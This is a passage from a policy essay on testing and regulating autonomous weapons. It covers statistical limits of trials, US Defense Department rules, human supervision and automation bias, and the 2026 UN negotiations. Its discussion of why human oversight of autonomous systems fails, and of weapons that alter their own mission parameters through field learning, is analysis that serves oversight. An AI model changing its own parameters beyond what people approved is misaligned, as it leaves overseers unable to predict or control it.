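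The Army would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without a single error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the Patriot would shoot down friendly aircraft on fewer than one sortie in 20,000, roughly its rate in Iraq. That is more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign.

Simulation can run 30,000 trials overnight, but only of situations its builders have included. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that they take place in the same conditions as use, and that the software stays unchanged.

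Learning in the field violates the assumptions that the software stays the same and that trials are independent, because what happens in one trial changes the weapon that enters the next. Strictly, the count of trials returns to zero after each update, so a weapon that updates itself after every engagement never gets beyond one trial. If the weapon is instead retrained periodically, testing each release from scratch is expensive but possible. Developers can reduce the cost by reusing old tests to check that nothing has got worse, but this does not show how the new version will handle scenes missing from those tests.

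Distribution shift breaks the assumption that conditions in the field match those in testing, so 299 successes in a temperate summer are little help in predicting the failure rate in a desert. Testers can partly address this by testing separately in each kind of terrain and weather, but they then need 299 successes in each one the claim is meant to cover.

Opponents break the same assumption on purpose, and running more ordinary trials does not help. KataGo could have played thousands of normal games without revealing its weakness. The researchers found it by training a program to attack it, and militaries can likewise pay people to attack their own weapons before an enemy does. But a failed attack shows only that those attackers, with their skill and budget, did not succeed. No set number of trials, like the 299 above, can establish how likely an enemy who has not yet tried is to succeed.

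Even when the model is frozen, identical copies may not fail independently. Flying 299 copies past the same hill on the same afternoon is closer to one trial than to 299. The same problem arises in use. The earlier figure of a 78 per cent chance of at least one failure among fifty radar-hunting weapons was calculated assuming independent failures. Suppose instead that every failure comes from a shared flaw triggered by a certain kind of haze, and that all fifty fly through the same weather. Then there is a 97 per cent chance that none fails and a 3 per cent chance that all fifty do. The average is 1.5 failures in both cases, but an army can plan for one or two failures much more easily than for fifty at once.

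### The American rules on testing

The United States has unusually detailed public rules on testing autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests to give "sufficient confidence" that a system will work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. Its definition of failure includes the effects of jamming, decoys and other enemy action, so a contractor cannot blame a failure on the enemy. The rules make a senior official responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds, but do not themselves specify a failure rate or number of trials.

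After the initial operational tests, the directive requires "appropriate" testing of any further change to the system to ensure that critical safety features have not got worse. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of what could cause such a change, which is a reasonable reading, though the directive does not mention machine learning. If applied strictly, this requirement would force a weapon that learns in the field to stop for tests after every update, which amounts to a ban in practice. But the officials who write the tests decide what is "appropriate", and the directive has no explicit rule for changes that a weapon makes to itself during a mission.

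The directive favours retraining instead. Before fielding, reviewers must verify that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found later. A modified weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. This resembles the IEEE committee's idea of judging user, system and environment together. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing requirements.

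These rules are due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the memorandum mentioned above, which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the rewrite as still pending in late July, and in November Lundgren and Wood still cited the 2023 version for the American definition. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, but as of early December it does not appear to have published a new text, so people outside government cannot yet know what the new testing rules will be.

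In the memorandum, the White House tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to carry out rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It ordered standardised methods for this within 120 days, to be published only "where appropriate". The memorandum defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard and hard to test, but it does not define predictability. Agencies must also make sure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That would stop a supplier from quietly retraining a weapon's model, but it does not cover a weapon that modifies itself.

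Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if the rewrite shortened testing. Others in Congress want to put testing rules into law, where the Pentagon could not change them on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and specify criteria for testing. It would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. The wording of that requirement comes almost directly from the directive.

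The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be the draft's most useful part, since ordinary use can produce far more trials than any test range, and near misses are more common than disasters. The repository would need to record which software version was running each time to be of much value, because analysts would otherwise combine results from weapons that no longer behave alike.

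The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the operational test office's funds by two-thirds. If Congress approved both the cut and the Senate text, the office would have more work and far less money. The bill's prospects were uncertain when Liang wrote, and the House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. The House version is broader in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would extend the directive to mission planning, which could mean the directive would cover generative models that propose targets but do not fire weapons.

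The Pentagon is preparing to use many more unmanned weapons. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) schedules a new autonomous warfare command to begin initial operations on 1 October 2027. Testers who started on the day of the memo and ran ten trials a day could complete about 3,000 by then. If one version of one weapon never failed in those trials, they would be enough to support a claim that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent.

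## Human supervision and legal limits as remedies

The IEEE committee's main remedy was a well-informed human in the loop. Such a person can prevent a mistake only by noticing, before the weapon fires, something the machine has missed. Besides the machine's label for an object, the operator needs to know which measurements led to that label, what else could have produced those measurements, and which friendly forces and civilians are nearby. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado knew the label but had no wider picture of the airspace to check it against.

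How much a human check helps depends on how often the operator approves the machine's mistakes:

chance of a wrong attack = chance that the machine proposes a wrong target × chance that the operator approves a wrong proposal

Suppose 2 per cent of a machine's proposals are wrong. An operator with a separate source of information, such as live video or a list of friendly flights, might approve one in ten of the wrong proposals, which reduces wrong attacks to 0.2 per cent of all proposals. An operator who sees only the machine's own icon might approve nine in ten, which leaves 1.8 per cent. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, but the second prevents only a tenth of the wrong attacks.

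Time is the other constraint, and it can be very short, as the committee's own examples show. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 9 km away, the software needs three seconds to track and classify it, and the gun must fire before the missile comes within 2 km. At 300 metres a second, the operator has about 20 seconds to decide. At 1,000 metres a second, the operator has four seconds, which is too little time to investigate a doubtful label, and several missiles may arrive at once. If authorities applied the committee's recommendation to Phalanx or Iron Dome, the operator would either approve everything or respond too late. The useful human decisions about these weapons come earlier, when people choose whether to switch on the automatic mode and which part of the sky it covers, and check whether friendly aircraft are due.

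Slower weapons leave an operator more time to intervene, but the operator needs a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. A commander may also value radio silence, and the surprise it allows, more than an operator's ability to monitor the weapon and shut it down, an example from UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016).

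### Why supervision fails

UNIDIR published that paper in the same year as the IEEE draft and argued that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm. It drew on accidents in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, such as nuclear plants. Small faults in these systems can combine in ways that operators cannot see, or cannot see in time. Automation can take some work away from people, but they then have to understand what the automation is doing. Surprises are especially likely when a machine acts without a direct instruction, its user has an incomplete idea of how it works, and it gives little feedback about what it will do next. All three conditions are likely with an autonomous weapon.

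A supervisor can also make people less careful. UNIDIR notes that people tend to take more risks when they feel protected, so operators may relax because the machine is usually right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, has contributed to accidents in aviation and in software-assisted medical diagnosis. UNIDIR quotes a 2004 paper by Cummings, which found that people tend to "disregard or not search for contradictory information" once a computer gives an answer, and that time pressure can make this worse. The Patriot crews, who were trained to react quickly and trust the system, fit that description.

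Operators can also be too sceptical. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, they disbelieved some correct instrument readings because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant worked. So telling operators to trust the machine less is not a general solution. They need to know when to distrust it, and they have fewer mistakes to learn from when the machine is more accurate.

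This evidence shows that supervision can fail, but it does not show how often a weapon's operator would approve a wrong target. Nor does it show that supervision is useless, and UNIDIR credits individuals' intuition with averting the use of nuclear weapons more than once. UNIDIR's conclusion that supervision is insufficient on its own seems well supported. It also argues that holding operators responsible for the mistakes of a weapon they cannot understand or control makes them scapegoats and does little to prevent the next accident.

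### Limits on the conditions of use

An army can also reduce unpredictability by narrowing the conditions under which a weapon may act. People set these limits before the attack, when they usually have more time to think.

| Limit | What it makes easier to predict | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Which objects the weapon could mistake for a target | The weapon ignores valuable targets that are not on the list, and the enemy can disguise listed ones |
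| Area | What lies near any possible target | The army must already know roughly where the enemy is |
| Duration | How far the scene can change after launch | The weapon cannot wait long for a hidden enemy to appear |
| Number of attacks | The greatest total harm from one launch | The army cannot easily overwhelm the enemy's defences |

The radar-hunting weapon described earlier searches a circle 40 km across, or about 1,260 square kilometres. Cutting the width to 4 km would reduce the area to about 13 square kilometres, and army staff might be able to check all of that for clinics and homes. But a radar on a lorry doing 40 km an hour could drive from the centre of the smaller circle to its edge in three minutes, so the army would need fresh information about the radar's location.

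Limits on duration matter because information about an area goes out of date. Suppose civilian vehicles pass an otherwise empty hilltop at random, once every five hours on average. The chance that at least one passes within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/5), which is about 10 per cent for a half-hour mission and 70 per cent for a six-hour one. A commander who checked the hilltop just before launch can therefore rely on that check much more for the half-hour mission.

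Limiting the number of attacks does little to make any single attack more predictable, but it contains the damage from a flaw that all the weapons share. An army that sent two of the fifty weapons in the earlier haze example, and checked the results before sending more, could stop after two failures. The delay would also give the enemy time to react.

All these limits work only if the weapon stays within them. If an enemy feeds it a false position, it may attack outside its permitted area while its records show that it stayed inside. A classifier can also mistake a bus for a tank within the permitted area. For weapons that act in seconds, though, limits set beforehand seem more dependable than supervision by a person watching a screen.

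### Why the law requires foresight

International humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war, already requires some foresight. The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, and prohibits weapons whose effects they cannot limit to such targets. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. A commander who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot make this comparison, because both sides of it are forecasts. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

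None of this requires certainty. A gunner cannot say exactly where each artillery shell will land, but knows roughly how widely the shells scatter. Similarly, the commander who launches the radar-hunting weapon may not need to know which radar it will hit, but does need a good idea of what is beside every radar it could hit.

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop international humanitarian law, called on states to adopt new binding rules. It recommended expressly ruling out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. It also recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limiting their targets and the duration, area and scale of their use, allowing them only where civilians are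 absent, and requiring effective human supervision.

The words "designed or used" match the IEEE committee's point that predictability depends on both design and use. The word "sufficiently" is difficult to apply because the Red Cross gave no figure for it. Requiring that people be able to explain a weapon's effects could also exclude an image classifier whose errors testers had measured well but could not explain. Whether that is a fault or an advantage depends on how much one trusts the tests.

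### The rolling text

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. From 2024, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch worked on a rolling text of draft elements for a possible agreement. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires "in the circumstances of their use".

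This wording covers particular uses rather than types of weapon, so the same weapon could be lawful at sea and unlawful in a town. It sets no threshold, and a sceptic could argue that it adds nothing because it refers to existing law. The more specific measures come later and mostly use "should". Those responsible should be able to anticipate and control the effects adequately, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. States should also test weapons with realistic simulations, train operators, and reduce automation bias as far as possible.

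Another clause, on learning in the field, says states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". At an online consultation in January 2026, some participants objected to the word "significantly", according to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. They had good reason, because the clause does not specify whether to judge each change separately or all together. The hypothetical gun that lowers its firing threshold after each missed drone makes only small changes, but they add up to a large one.

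But without that word, the clause might prohibit trivial adjustments, such as a small change of route. The text also doesn't define "mission parameters", which may be a more serious gap. If the phrase covers only things like area, duration and target type, a weapon could rewrite the model it uses to identify tanks without changing any of these parameters. Acheson also reports that some participants wanted to restore previously agreed language on predictability and reliability, and that one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems outright.

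### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, In den Bosch presented it in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said it included prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risk that depend on people being able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. The report therefore kept the idea of foreseeable effects in some form. He did not quote the December ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit, so his summary does not show whether the report kept that wording.

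The clause on mission parameters seems to have disappeared very late. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey was still explaining a few hours before adoption that it understood a draft paragraph on the subject to allow a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a person had already authorised. A week later, France's list of elements missing from the report included limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters, legal reviews of modified systems, and the technical details of testing. The United States said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. The report thus appears weakest on weapons that change after approval, the problem the IEEE committee identified in 2016.

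Other deletions were more contentious. American and Russian diplomats pushed through extensive cuts on the last day, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) and by IANS in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They removed requirements for weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, for users to consider ethics, and for people to review targets identified by AI before a strike. The two delegations each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The December text did not contain the words "predictable" and "reliable", so negotiators had presumably put them back during 2026.

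Statements in the meeting partly support this account. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on human control. The United States, by contrast, praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that the United States had refused the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The final wording looks like a compromise, since Italy described people as exercising the control "directly or indirectly".

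Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The next decision was up to the convention's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Support for a treaty had grown. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text in September 2025 and more than 70 a year later. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But on the opening day, Le Poidevin's *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026)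 had reported that the US and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on such rules.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority had backed, was weakened. By about two o'clock on the morning of Saturday 21 November, it had become a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

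The parties therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, though he names only Russia as refusing particular words in the final hours. The conference president, Julien Thoni, was more positive. He told the news agency AFP, in a report published by The New Indian Express as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), that the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can permit but regulate.

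### Treaties, existing law and testing

Supporters of binding rules argue that existing law is too general. If each government decides for itself how well it must foresee a weapon's effects, standards may differ widely. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches". The Red Cross said in March that the text should clarify how the law applies to these weapons and add specific measures.

Russia replied that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that these weapons could make war less harmful. It would let each state decide what form human control takes. Turkey said that the September text created no new legal standards and should not become the basis of a binding treaty. The United States has not rejected all further work, and told the September meeting that it wanted more detail on how existing rules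 apply. India favoured continued discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology.

A weapon whose effects nobody can foresee is already hard to use lawfully, which weakens the objection to writing the rule down, since a state that follows existing law would give up little. The main disagreement is probably about concrete limits, such as a maximum duration or a ban on learning in the field, which could require a military to give up something useful. A treaty with such limits would do less if the main producers stayed out. Løvold thinks the treaty's supporters must now pursue one outside the convention. South Africa, which also wants negotiations, had warned that moving elsewhere would deepen divisions.

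Cummings prefers strict testing to bans. A testing rule is based on what a weapon can do in stated conditions, and a government can adopt one without waiting for Russia. Someone must still set a pass mark, though, and testing gives little assurance about rare failures or inventive enemies. Sufficiently strict tests might have nearly the same practical effect as a ban on the generative models that she considers highly unsuitable for weapons.

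### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, reliability also became the subject of a contract dispute. The AI company Anthropic prohibited the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. According to Varella, the Pentagon pressed the company to change these terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the most advanced AI was "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, and that the means of overseeing them well enough to keep civilians and soldiers safe did not yet exist.

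The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Varella, who works for a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, calls this retaliation. The government can reasonably argue that a private supplier should not decide which lawful weapons a country may have. Some critics of autonomous weapons partly agree. Varella cites five academics who argue that companies cannot be the last check on unreasonable government demands, though they conclude that the legal standards should be much higher.

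Amodei's objection was about the reliability of current systems, so it could stop applying as models improve. Even then, a reliable weapon would not necessarily be predictable.

Hours after the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement reportedly bars using the company's AI to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The effect of this limit depends on what those rules require. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon is now rewriting, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every attack.
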